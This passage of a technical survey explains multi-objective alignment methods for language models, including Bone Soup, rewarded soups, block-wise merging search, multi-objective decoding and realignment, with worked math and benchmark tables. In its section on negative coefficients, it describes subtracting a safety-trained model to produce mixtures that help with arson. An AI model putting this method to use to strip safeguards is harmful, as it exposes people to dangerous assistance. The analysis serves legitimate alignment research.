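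The plain average is not on the Pareto front, because the point (1.6, −0.26) scores higher on both rewards, at about −1.95 and −4.15. A user should therefore prefer that point to the average however they weigh the two rewards.

Choosing a different coefficient helps only partly. Every point on the line through the source models, including points beyond either end, satisfies x + y = 2. The optimum has x + y = 1.4, so no coefficient reaches it. The best coefficient on the second model is 5/7, which gives about (2.43, −0.43) and a mean reward of −2.86. This recovers 0.64 of the 0.9 that the plain average loses. The remaining 0.26 is lost because both parameters share one coefficient.

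The whole front can be calculated in the same way. For a preference weight m on the second reward, the best model is

x = 1 + 2m, y = 1 − 8m/(1 + 3m).

As m goes from 0 to 1, this traces a curve from the first source model to the second that lies below the straight line between them except at the two ends. Every mixture strictly between the source models is therefore worse on both rewards than some point on the curve.

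### Bone Soup

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose Bone Soup, which trains each source model on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant, instead of on a single objective. The source models therefore sit in the interior of the front rather than at its far ends. With n objectives, the method has four steps.

First, the developer chooses a share β for the dominant reward, larger than 1/n and smaller than one. (The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same letter for something unrelated.) The other rewards split the remainder equally, and each gets a share of

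s = (1 − β)/(n − 1).

Second, the developer writes these shares as a square matrix B with β on the diagonal and s everywhere else. Column i lists the reward shares for source model i. A rewarded soup is the special case β = 1, in which B is the identity matrix.

Third, the developer trains the n source models with PPO, each on its own mixture. Each run is ordinary scalarized training, and there are as many runs as in a rewarded soup.

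The last step converts a user's preference weights μ into mixing coefficients c. It looks for coefficients that make the combined reward shares of the source models equal to the user's preferences, which means solving Bc = μ, or

c = B⁻¹μ.

The structure of B makes this easy to do by hand. Row i of the equation reads βci + s × (the sum of the other coefficients) = μi. Each column of B sums to one and so do the preference weights, so the coefficients must also sum to one. The sum of the other coefficients is then 1 − ci, and

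ci = (μi − s)/(β − s).

Bone Soup mixtures are therefore always affine combinations of the source models, but not always convex ones. An objective's coefficient is negative when the user's weight on it is below s, its share in every other source model. Any average of the source models would give the objective a share of at least s, so matching a lower weight requires a negative coefficient.

With two objectives and β = 0.6, s is 0.4. For a user with preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients are c1 = (0.8 − 0.4)/0.2 = 2 and c2 = (0.2 − 0.4)/0.2 = −1. The mixture is an extrapolation, equal to twice the first source model minus the second. If a developer lets users set the weight on the first objective in steps of 0.1, only 3 of the 11 settings (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) give nonnegative coefficients, compared with 7 when β = 0.8. At the extreme preference (1, 0), the coefficients are 3 and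 −2 for β = 0.6, but only 1.33 and −0.33 for β = 0.8.

In the two-parameter example, training on these mixtures gives source models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). For equal preferences, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, and the mixture lands at (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum at (2, −0.6). For preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the options compare as follows:

| Model | Position | Weighted reward |
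|---|---|---|
| True optimum | (1.40, 0.00) | −2.24 |
| Bone Soup, coefficients 2 and −1 | (1.40, −0.19) | −2.30 |
| Best point on the line through (1, 1) and (3, −1) | (1.77, 0.23) | −2.46 |
| Rewarded soup, coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 | (1.40, 0.60) | −2.82 |
| Bone Soup's source models, coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 | (1.88, −0.51) | −2.88 |

The last row uses the preference weights directly as coefficients and has the worst result. This doesn't account for the first source model's training reward, which already puts 40 percent of its weight on the second objective. Better source models help little here without the right coefficients.

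The best models lie on a curve, the Pareto front. A rewarded soup lies on the straight line between the curve's two ends, while Bone Soup uses the line through two points nearer the middle. Bone Soup's line stays close to the curve around the middle but moves away from it toward the ends, which explains both the method's success and its limits. At a preference of (1, 0), Bone Soup reaches (1, 0.06) and scores −0.87 on the first reward, while the plain source model scores zero, the maximum. At (0.9, 0.1), the rewarded soup is still slightly ahead.

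In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two rewards, each with the same curvature in every direction, but with curvature that differs between the two. They prove that Bone Soup beats a rewarded soup whenever the first preference weight is within √(2β² − 2β + 1)/2 of one half. This means a weight from 0.14 to 0.86 for β = 0.6, and from 0.09 to 0.91 for β = 0.8.

The theorem's comparison favors Bone Soup more than it appears to, because the rewarded soup uses the preference weights as coefficients. Under the same assumptions, Rame and colleagues' first result shows that a rewarded soup with tuned coefficients is exactly optimal. So the theorem is about choosing coefficients without a search. The two-parameter example is a stronger argument for Bone Soup, because tuning the coefficients alone is not enough there.

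### Results on long answers

The main test of Bone Soup is long-form question answering, in which a model reads one or more passages and writes a full answer to a question that may be ambiguous. One reward model scores each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, a second scores each sentence for false or unverifiable statements, and a third scores the whole answer for completeness. These objectives conflict because a complete answer tends to include material that is not strictly relevant. The base model, T5-large, is small by current standards and was fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on 2,853 training examples.

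For each pair of objectives, Xie and colleagues evaluated mixtures at 11 preference settings on 500 test questions. The table gives the hypervolumes, where higher is better:

| Objectives | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup, β = 0.6 | Bone Soup, β = 0.7 | Bone Soup, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
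| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

With β = 0.7, Bone Soup improved on the rewarded soup by 21, 9 and 12 percent. It was also ahead at the other two values of β and, in further runs, with other random seeds. It did not give users finer control. Xie and colleagues measured how often two preference settings produced models whose rewards were in the same order as the preferences. The order matched for 98 to 100 percent of pairs with rewarded soups and 93 to 100 percent with Bone Soup.

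The paper also lists scalarized training with hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, but those fronts contain only two or three models each. A front with 11 models covers more area almost automatically, so these numbers are not evidence that Bone Soup beats scalarized training. The plotted fronts are a better guide, and there Bone Soup is close to the scalarized models on factuality against relevance and ahead of them on the other two pairs. With all three objectives at once, Bone Soup's front dominated that of the scalarized models, which in turn dominated the rewarded soup's.

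GPT-4 also judged Bone Soup better than the rewarded soup on factuality and relevance, but there was no human evaluation. The paper also reports gains over rewarded soups on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, using the larger LLaMA-2 7B.

To choose β, the developer trains source models for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps and keeps the value with the best hypervolume. If the short runs are discarded, they add 60 percent to the training compute. In this experiment, 0.6 gave the best hypervolume in the short runs for all three pairs, but after full training the best values were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Using 0.6 for every pair lowered hypervolume by at most 0.03.

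Bone Soup is also less modular than methods that train each source model on a single objective. Each of its source models trains on a mixture of all the rewards, so adding an objective changes every mixture and requires retraining every source model.

### What each part contributes

Bone Soup changes several things at once, and its appendix makes it possible to separate some of them.

Mixed rewards seem to make better source models, apart from where those models lie. In the factuality runs, training on factuality alone quickly raised the KL divergence from the reference model to a limit that ends training early. Mixed rewards kept training stable for longer, and the resulting model scored higher on factuality, even though factuality was only part of its reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that several reward models correct one another's mistakes. Bone Soup may therefore lead rewarded soups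 partly because the source models for rewarded soups stopped training too soon. The lead might be smaller if the single-reward runs trained stably.

The evidence supports mixing the rewards in general more than it supports the particular form of B. The researchers compared the symmetric matrices with eight random ones, which also had one dominant reward per source model, with a share between 0.6 and 0.8. They ranked all the methods on the three pairs of objectives, and the rewarded soup came last on each. The chosen Bone Soup had an average rank of 3.7 out of 12, but one of the random matrices averaged 4.0, as good as the symmetric matrix with β = 0.7.

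The appendix tests the shortcut from the last row of the earlier table, which uses the preference weights directly as coefficients for merging Bone Soup's source models. According to the main text, the shortcut did worse than a rewarded soup for the factuality and completeness pair but slightly better for the other two pairs, while the appendix describes it as worse than a rewarded soup. In both accounts, it did worse than the full method.

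The shortcut in this test uses the wrong coefficients, and because preference weights are never negative, it also stays between the source models. The front therefore loses both its ends. At a preference of (1, 0), for example, the shortcut can only return the first source model, which was trained partly on the other reward. No ablation keeps the correct formula and cuts off only the negative values, so the ablations do not isolate the effect of the negative coefficients.

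The full method has one more ingredient. After mixing, it moves the result θ away from the reference model:

θ′ = (1 + α)θ − αθ0,

with α between 0.1 and 0.5, chosen on validation data. If the mixing coefficients were 2 and −1 and α is 0.5, the final model is 3θ1 − 1.5θ2 − 0.5θ0. This second extrapolation is independent of the first, and a developer could apply it to a rewarded soup just as well. The appendix tests it only on helpfulness and harmlessness, where it moved the front outward. It gives a plot and no hypervolumes, and the paper describes no such step for the rewarded soups it compares against. The published gains are therefore an upper limit on what mixed rewards and the matrix formula achieve without it.

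### Searching for better coefficients

When the source models already exist, a developer can only change how they are combined. The quadratic analysis suggests using a separate coefficient for each parameter, because a mixture loses reward by using one coefficient for all of them. In the two-parameter example, a coefficient of 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y reaches the optimum exactly, without negative coefficients. Rame and colleagues point to an existing merging method that sets each parameter's coefficient from an estimate of its curvature, but note that such estimates are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

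A compromise that takes less compute is to divide the network into a few blocks of layers and give each block its own coefficient. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a search method called MOBO-Merge. With four blocks, two source models need four coefficients and three source models need eight. Even for two models, a grid with steps of 0.1 would contain 14,641 mixtures, and testing each one means running benchmarks on it.

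MOBO-Merge uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next mixture. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each benchmark score from the coefficients and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the mixture with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, updates the predictions and repeats the process 100 times. The search uses 30 percent of each benchmark's questions. The mixtures on the resulting front are then scored on the other 70 percent, so that luck on the questions used to find a mixture cannot raise its final score.

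The researchers merged existing versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B that specialize in following instructions, mathematics and, in the three-model tests, code. They compared guided search with random search for plain linear mixing, TIES and four-block mixing. The table shows average hypervolume over ten runs, with guided search first and random search second. Values are comparable only within a row.

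| Source models | Linear | TIES | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two | 0.0659 / 0.0664 | 0.0847 / 0.0739 | 0.0737 / 0.0677 |
| Qwen, three | 0.0131 / 0.0129 | 0.0184 / 0.0145 | 0.0161 / 0.0144 |
| Llama, two | 0.1036 / 0.1017 | 0.1145 / 0.0764 | 0.1057 / 0.0879 |
| Llama, three | 0.0430 / 0.0367 | 0.0429 / 0.0055 | 0.0634 / 0.0289 |

Guided search won 11 of the 12 comparisons. It had a slight advantage because it tested 4 to 18 starting mixtures before its 100 guided steps, while random search tested 100 in total. These extra tests can hardly explain the largest gaps, such as the one for three Llama models, where guided search more than doubled the hypervolume of four-block mixing.

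For linear mixing of two models, the search method made almost no difference, because there is only one coefficient to choose and 100 random values cover its range thoroughly. A developer with a two-model rewarded soup can simply try 11 evenly spaced coefficients.

These results support the quadratic analysis. With guided search, four-block mixing beat linear mixing in all four cases, by 2 percent for two Llama models and by 47 percent for three. Extra coefficients are not the only way to improve on a plain average, since TIES beat four-block mixing in three of the four cases. With random search, four-block mixing of three Llama models did worse than linear mixing, so more coefficients help only if the search can find good values for them.

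These source models differ in skill, and skills need not conflict. In one of the Qwen runs, some mixtures beat both source models at following instructions and at mathematics. In the Llama run shown alongside it, no mixture did so, and improving one skill meant weakening the other. The study did not include safety or any other learned reward, so it is unclear whether separate coefficients for each block would preserve refusals.

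### Training on mixed data

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) apply the main idea of Bone Soup to supervised training in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. They mix training data where Bone Soup mixes rewards, and they want one model that performs well on every objective rather than a range of models for different users.

The researchers' case for training on mixed objectives starts with two failures of specialist models. In the first experiment, they merged a version of Qwen3-4B trained only on mathematics with one trained only on code. As the code model's coefficient rose, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85 percent to below 50 percent. No coefficient kept both skills at the specialists' level. The researchers then trained one model on 70 percent mathematics and 30 percent code, and another on the reverse proportions. Mixtures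 of these two models did well on both skills across a wide range of coefficients.

In the second failure, the merged model did not switch between behaviors on request. One source model was trained to give short, direct answers and the other to reason at length first, and the merged model followed whichever had the larger coefficient, regardless of the request. When the source models were trained on 70/30 blends, the merged model gave short or long answers as requested. An aligned model also has to switch between behaviors, because it should help with some prompts and refuse others. Averaging two models that were each trained on only one of these behaviors may blur the distinction, though the experiment did not test refusals.

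The full method finds the blends automatically over several rounds. In the first round, the developer trains each source model on one kind of data, then merges the models with many different coefficients, chosen by the same kind of guided search as in MOBO-Merge, and tests the resulting mixtures. The mixture with the best average score becomes the starting point for the next round. For each skill, the developer also picks the mixture that scores highest on that skill while meeting a minimum score on the others. The coefficients of that mixture set the data blend for the skill's next source model. If the best mathematics mixture has coefficients of 0.7 on the mathematics model and 0.3 on the code model, the next mathematics model trains on 70 percent mathematics data and 30 percent code data.

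Because averaging approximates scalarized training, testing a mixture of models can stand in for training a new model on the corresponding blend of data. Restarting every source model from the merged one keeps them from drifting apart. All the coefficients are nonnegative, so each new blend is an average of the previous ones, and the blends can only move toward each other. Bone Soup starts from similar blends but uses negative coefficients to reach more extreme ones.

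Kim and colleagues report that their method had the highest average score across five benchmarks in mathematics, code and instruction following, on both Qwen3-4B and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The advantage was largest in instruction following, but it did not hold in every case. On MATH-500, their Qwen model scored 82.4 percent, while a linear merge of specialists with carefully chosen coefficients scored 83.1 percent. Specialists can therefore still merge well for a particular skill if the developer searches for the right coefficients.

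The rounds are short, and together they took 70 to 75 percent as much training as the specialists. A version with a single round took twice as much training as the specialists, because it trains one set of models to find the blends and another to use them. These figures leave out the benchmark runs needed to test the mixtures.

The blends also carried over to a much smaller model. The researchers trained and merged versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B using the blends and coefficients found for Qwen3-4B, without a new search. The average score was 37.5, compared with 34.1 for a uniform merge of specialists and 33.4 for one model trained on an even blend. Code and instruction following improved, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from 37 percent with the uniform merge to 32 percent. A developer could use such a recipe to avoid a search on a large model, after checking that it does not reduce performance on the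 objective that matters most.

### Training the mixture itself

All of these methods train each source model to score well by itself, without accounting for the later mixing. *Conditional Language Policy* (2024) trains the mixture itself. At each training step, the method draws random preference weights, combines the sets of parameters with those weights as coefficients, and generates answers with the resulting model. It scores the answers using the same weights on the rewards and updates all the sets of parameters together. By the chain rule, the update for each set is the gradient at the mixture multiplied by that set's coefficient. After training, a user's preference weights can serve directly as mixing coefficients, because the parameters were trained to be mixed this way.

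In the two-parameter example, if all preferences are equally likely and such training finds the best pair of endpoints for mixing, those endpoints are (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18), a little below the peaks of the two rewards. Averaged over all preferences, their mixtures fall short of the true optimum by 0.05, compared with 0.09 for Bone Soup with β = 0.6 and 0.51 for a rewarded soup that uses preference weights as coefficients. This better average comes with lower scores at the ends of the range. A user who cares only about the first reward gets a score of −0.53, where a specialist would score zero.

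## Combining output probabilities instead of parameters

All the methods so far mix parameters, which requires source models with the same architecture and usually a shared starting point. A developer can instead keep the source models separate, run them all on the same prompt, and combine the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this multi-objective decoding. Like a rewarded soup, it uses one source model per objective, and changing the balance between objectives takes no training. It has to run every source model for every token, but it has an exact formula for the best combination, which parameter averaging lacks.

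### Deriving the rule

Suppose that each source model is the optimum for its own reward ri, with the same reference model and the same penalty strength β, so that πi equals π0 × exp(ri/β) after rescaling. Now raise each model's probability to the power of the user's preference weight for that objective, and multiply the results. The rewards in the exponents add up:

π1^μ1 × … × πN^μN = π0^(μ1 + … + μN) × exp((μ1r1 + … + μNrN)/β) × (a factor that depends only on x).

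The preference weights sum to one, so π0 appears to the first power. After rescaling, the product is the optimum for the weighted reward μ1r1 + … + μNrN, the model that scalarized training would produce if it worked perfectly. In practice, a program takes a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Parameter averaging gives approximately the same result when the source models are close together. Shi and colleagues point out that the two methods are identical if the models differ only in a final linear layer.

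The derivation holds only if every source model was trained with the same penalty strength β. Otherwise, a model trained with a weaker penalty would count for more than its preference weight, because it has moved further from the reference model. If model i was trained with strength βi, the exponent μiβi/β corrects for this.

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers: a full answer, a compromise that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The helpfulness rewards are 2, 1.2 and 0, the harmlessness rewards are 0, 1.2 and 2, and β is 1.

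| Model | Full answer | Compromise | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Helpful model | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Harmless model | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Average of the two models' probabilities | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Product with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Averaging the probabilities gives the compromise only 0.28, less than the reference model gives it. Averaging amounts to picking one of the two models at random for each answer, and neither model favors the compromise. The product favors answers that have a reasonable probability under both models.

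The product also has the weakness of scalarized training. If the compromise scored 0.9 on both objectives instead of 1.2, its weighted reward would be lower than that of the two extreme answers, and its probability would fall to 0.31.

### Other penalties

Shi and colleagues extend the rule to penalties that average a convex function f(π/π0) over the reference model's answers. The KL penalty is the case f(u) = u log u. The slope f′ converts the ratio πi/π0 into model i's reward, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The rule averages these rewards using the preference weights, then converts the average back into a probability. For the KL penalty, the conversion is a logarithm, so the rule gives the product. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, the rule gives a weighted harmonic mean, 1/(μ1/π1 + … + μN/πN).

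For these other penalties, the unknown constant is inside the formula, so rescaling no longer removes it. The researchers avoid the problem by looking for a single best answer, the most probable under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that the formula without the constant finds such an answer, but the user cannot choose the threshold.

Some penalties allow no such rule. The slope of f has to grow without limit as the ratio approaches zero, which stops the trained models from ruling out any answer completely. Otherwise, the models can lose the information needed for a compromise. Shi and colleagues give an example with four answers and no penalty. The first reward is 1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2, and the second reward is the reverse. Both rewards give 0.5 to the same one of the two remaining answers and 0 to the other. The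 answer worth 0.5 is the best compromise, but the models' probabilities don't show which one it is, because the first model always chooses answer 1 and the second always chooses answer 2.

### From whole answers to single tokens

The product rule is exact for the probabilities of whole answers, but nobody can compute it in that form because rescaling would require a sum over every possible answer. Practical methods instead apply the rule one token at a time, which generally gives a different result.

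Suppose two models both begin an answer with A or B, with equal probability. After A, they always continue in the same way. After B, the first model continues with C 99 percent of the time and with D otherwise, while the second does the reverse. Every answer that begins with B is therefore bad for one of the objectives, and the whole-answer rule chooses A 83 percent of the time. The token rule chooses A only half the time, because it uses only the first token's probabilities, which are equal.

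Shi and colleagues prove their main theorem for whole answers, but the algorithm they test chooses the best token at each step, so the optimality guarantee does not cover it. They say this change reduces performance only slightly, but they do not prove it, and their conclusion lists possible degradation from token-level decoding as a limitation.

### Affine coefficients and the KL penalty

The same derivation works for coefficients w1, …, wN that do not sum to one, provided that the reference model makes up the difference:

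π0^(1 − w1 − … − wN) × π1^w1 × … × πN^wN ∝ π0 × exp((w1r1 + … + wNrN)/β),

where ∝ means equal up to rescaling. This is the task-vector formula with log-probabilities in place of parameters, and log πi − log π0 takes the place of Δi.

Let s be the sum of the coefficients, and write each one as wi = sμi. The right-hand side becomes π0 × exp((μ1r1 + … + μNrN)/(β/s)), the optimum for the same weighted reward with a KL penalty of strength β/s. When s is below one, the reference model has a positive coefficient and the penalty is stronger than in training. When s is above one, the mixture is an extrapolation and the penalty is weaker. In the example with three answers:

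| Coefficients | Coefficient of the reference model | Equivalent KL strength | Probability of the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0.43 |
| 3, 3 | −5 | 1/6 | 0.62 |

For single-objective source models, going beyond the hull in this direction therefore has the same effect as training with a smaller β, including the greater risk of over-optimization. A negative wi instead rewards answers for scoring badly on objective i.

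When the source models were trained on mixed rewards, as in Bone Soup, negative coefficients can instead recover the reward mix the user wants. In the earlier example with coefficients of 2 and −1, the exponent contains 2(0.6r1 + 0.4r2) − (0.4r1 + 0.6r2), which equals the desired 0.8r1 + 0.2r2, and the penalty stays the same. Bone Soup's formula for the coefficients is therefore exact when applied to the probabilities of whole answers, although it is only a heuristic when applied to parameters.

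In practice, source models are only approximately optimal, and large coefficients magnify their errors. Shi and colleagues show that if each model's log-probabilities are within L of the optimum, and each model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most C, then a convex mixture's KL divergence from the true optimum is at most 2e^C × L. Before rescaling, a convex average of log-probabilities has an error no larger than that of the worst source model. With coefficients of 5 and −4, the combined error can reach 9L.

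### Realigning a single model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived the affine formula for several rewards in an appendix. Their experiments use the simplest case, one aligned model and its reference model, with the next token drawn from the combined logits

λ × (aligned logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference logits).

This approximates retraining with a KL strength of β/λ, so a developer can try many penalties after a single training run.

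To test the approximation, the researchers trained T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They then compared realigned models, with λ from 0.5 to 10, with models retrained at the corresponding values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above one. Both methods showed that the original penalty was too strong.

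Extrapolation did less well on a second measure, which counts how often a model gives the summary people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the one they rejected. The realigned and retrained models were close for small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the approximation fails in the extrapolation region. This measure tests the claimed equivalence more directly than win rates do, because it depends on the probabilities themselves, while win rates only show whether the models' summaries are about equally good.

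With the chat model Zephyr-7b, λ = 10 produced words that ran together. The model scored best on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, at about λ = 1, and nearly as well at λ = 0.5. The team then retrained the model at the matching KL strength of 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but did better on mathematics. Using λ to find a promising KL strength and then retraining once avoids having to run two models permanently.

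### Tests with several objectives

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B with PPO on separate rewards, then compared multi-objective decoding with rewarded soups and scalarized training. For Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the Pareto front for multi-objective decoding generally lay above the other two. For an assistant with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, multi-objective decoding beat rewarded soups on every pair of rewards, but scalarized training did better on the pair of harmlessness and humor.

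The paper's headline gain, 12.8 percent over rewarded soups, comes from weighting all three assistant rewards equally. The weighted scores were 0.44 and 0.39. A percentage means little here, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Over ten mixed weightings, decoding had the higher weighted score in seven, and the soup won in three cases where helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or more. With equal weights, the two methods also struck different balances:

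| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Neither model dominates the other, so part of the difference may come from the preference weights affecting each method differently.

Because the method always chooses the top token, it also does not define a distribution to sample from. The researchers therefore could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model, which would have helped show whether high rewards came from over-optimization. They instead offer sample answers as evidence that the method stayed close to the reference model.

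Multi-objective decoding also works with source models that differ too much to average. In one test, the team reversed the signs of two sets of attention matrices in the last two layers of a model. The reversals cancel, so the model computes the same function, but the rewarded soup's Pareto front became clearly worse. Decoding uses only the models' outputs, so it does not depend on how a network arranges its parameters.

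The source models can differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. Higher scores are better, except for toxicity.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
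| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Feedback model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Combined, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Combined, 0.75 on the coding model, 0.1 and 0.15 on the others | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The last combination beat the coding model on every test and had the best code score of all, but with equal weights the code score fell below every source model's. The theory guarantees a good trade-off between the models' implied rewards, but benchmark scores may not follow those rewards.

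### Negative coefficients in practice

The same paper includes one test outside the hull. Starting from Alpaca-7B, the researchers trained one model on data about which answer was better and another on data about which was safer. They raised the first model's coefficient from 1 to 5 and lowered the second's from 0 to −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. The helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at coefficients of 4 and −3, then dropped to 7.49 at 5 and −4.

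The answers became steadily more dangerous but remained mostly fluent. When asked for help with arson, the combined models complied in an increasingly enthusiastic tone. Mixing the parameters with the same coefficients still gave a readable answer at 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onward the model repeated a single word. This suggests that extrapolating log-probabilities degrades the text less than extrapolating parameters, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and a few sample answers.

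Shi and colleagues conclude that training a model to be safe also teaches it what is unsafe, so no one needs to train a harmful model separately. Developers who release source models openly have reason for caution, because anyone can choose the coefficients. The coefficients in this test always sum to one, which leaves out the reference model. The experiment therefore does not test the other kind of extrapolation, in which all objectives keep positive coefficients and the penalty weakens.

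### Merge and Guide

Multi-objective decoding needs more compute with each added objective because every source model must run. Merge and Guide, from Xie and colleagues, limits the extra compute by mixing parameters first and combining outputs afterwards. The base model is a Bone Soup mixture for the user's preference weights. A second mixture guides it with value models, networks that predict the final reward from an unfinished answer.

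The explicit version trains one value model per objective to give a score V to every possible next token, then averages the parameters of these value models. At each step it chooses the token that maximizes

πbase × exp(γV),

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. The implicit version needs no separate value models. It averages the parameters of models trained on single rewards and multiplies πbase by (πmerged/π0)^γ.

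Implicit guidance is an affine combination of log-probabilities, with coefficients of 1, γ and −γ on the base, merged and reference models. If the base and merged models were both optimal for the user's weighted reward, implicit guidance would be another way to weaken the KL penalty, giving the optimum for a strength of β/(1 + γ) instead of β.

Xie and colleagues argue that guidance can only choose among tokens that the base model already makes plausible. When they guided a fixed base model to trade off faithfulness against summary quality, the results stayed in a small region whatever the value of γ. Mixing a base model for each preference produced a much wider front.

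On helpfulness and harmlessness, with LLaMA-2 7B, the explicit version's hypervolume was 15.3 percent higher than multi-objective decoding's and 4.4 percent higher than that of Bone Soup alone. Most of the lead over multi-objective decoding therefore came from the base model. On helpfulness and humor, guidance raised hypervolume more, by 15.8 percent over Bone Soup. These figures come from running the value models separately and adding their predictions. On the two assistant tasks, merging the value models into one lowered hypervolume by only about 2 percent.

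Another evaluation used GPT-4 as a judge, in case the gains came from exploiting the reward models. The merged explicit version still had a better front than rewarded soups, but this evaluation did not include multi-objective decoding or Bone Soup, so it does not confirm the gains over those two methods.

### Diffusion models

An image generator based on diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the model draws the next image from a normal distribution with a mean μi and a variance σi². (Here μi is a mean, and wi stands for the preference weights.) A product of normal distributions is also normal after rescaling, so the product rule has a simple form:

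1/σ² = w1/σ1² + … + wN/σN²,

μ = σ² × (w1μ1/σ1² + … + wNμN/σN²).

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that this combination is exactly optimal at every step. A model with a smaller variance has more influence on the combined mean. For two equally weighted models with means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.25, the combined mean is 0.8.

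The result is exact because the researchers replace the usual objective, which rewards the finished image, with one that rewards each step by the expected score if the pre-trained model completed the image from there. The new objective also applies a KL penalty at each step. An earlier method, DeRaDiff, used the same sampling procedure as an approximation for the usual objective. The proof therefore gives a new justification for a known procedure but does not make it more accurate for finished images. The source models in the experiments were trained with a method for the usual objective, so they do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

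The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with one reward for matching the prompt and another for visual appeal, on 25 prompts about colored objects:

| Weight on matching the prompt | Combined steps: match, appeal | Rewarded soup: match, appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65, 0.02 | 0.65, −0.12 |

Combining the steps did at least as well as the soup on both rewards at every weight. It took 10.14 seconds per image, compared with 5.08 for the soup. Two methods that use reward models during generation took 122 and 185 seconds.

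The theorem covers only nonnegative weights. Extrapolating with a negative weight can make the combined 1/σ² negative if the variances differ, and then no normal distribution exists. For example, with the variances of 1 and 0.25 above, weights of 2 and −1 give 1/σ² = −2. This cannot happen if all the variances are equal and the weights sum to one, in which case only the mean moves beyond the source models. Language models do not have this problem because they choose from a finite list of tokens, so a program can always rescale the combined probabilities.

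### Memory and running time

Unlike a parameter mixture, methods that combine outputs need several networks in memory and have to run all of them for every token:

| Method, for N objectives | Networks to run |
|---|---|
| Parameter mixing | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding, coefficients that sum to one | N |
| Multi-objective decoding with the reference model | N + 1 |
| Decoding-time realignment of one model | 2 |
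| Merge and Guide, explicit, merged value models | 2 |
| Merge and Guide, implicit, merged value models | 3 |

With two objectives, Merge and Guide is no more efficient than multi-objective decoding. The explicit version becomes more efficient at three objectives and the implicit version at four. Merge and Guide also requires more training, because each objective needs a value model or a single-reward model in addition to the source models for Bone Soup.

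Shi and colleagues reduce memory use with low-rank adapters, keeping one copy of the base network and a small adapter for each objective, but the network still has to run once per adapter. *Decoding-time Realignment* also tests mixing the parameters of the aligned and reference models, which halves the resources needed to run them but lowers performance. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) aims to avoid the doubled time and memory of realignment by putting the same control into a single model.

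A service with many users can answer every request by combining outputs from the same loaded networks, choosing the coefficients separately for each request, whereas parameter mixing needs a separate set of parameters for each balance of objectives. A developer who wants one fixed balance can search for it by combining outputs, then train or merge a single model to match it.

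## Moving along the line from a model to its aligned version

With only one aligned model, the developer has a single coefficient to choose. The mixtures of a reference model θ0 and an aligned model θ1 lie on the line

θ(t) = θ0 + tΔ = (1 − t)θ0 + tθ1,

where Δ is the aligned model's task vector. Values of t between 0 and 1 undo part of the fine-tuning, and values above 1 exaggerate it. Decoding-time realignment does the same with log-probabilities, where t corresponds to a change in the KL penalty. No such formula holds exactly for parameters, so developers have to find the effect of t by experiment.

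### Between a base model and its instruction-tuned version

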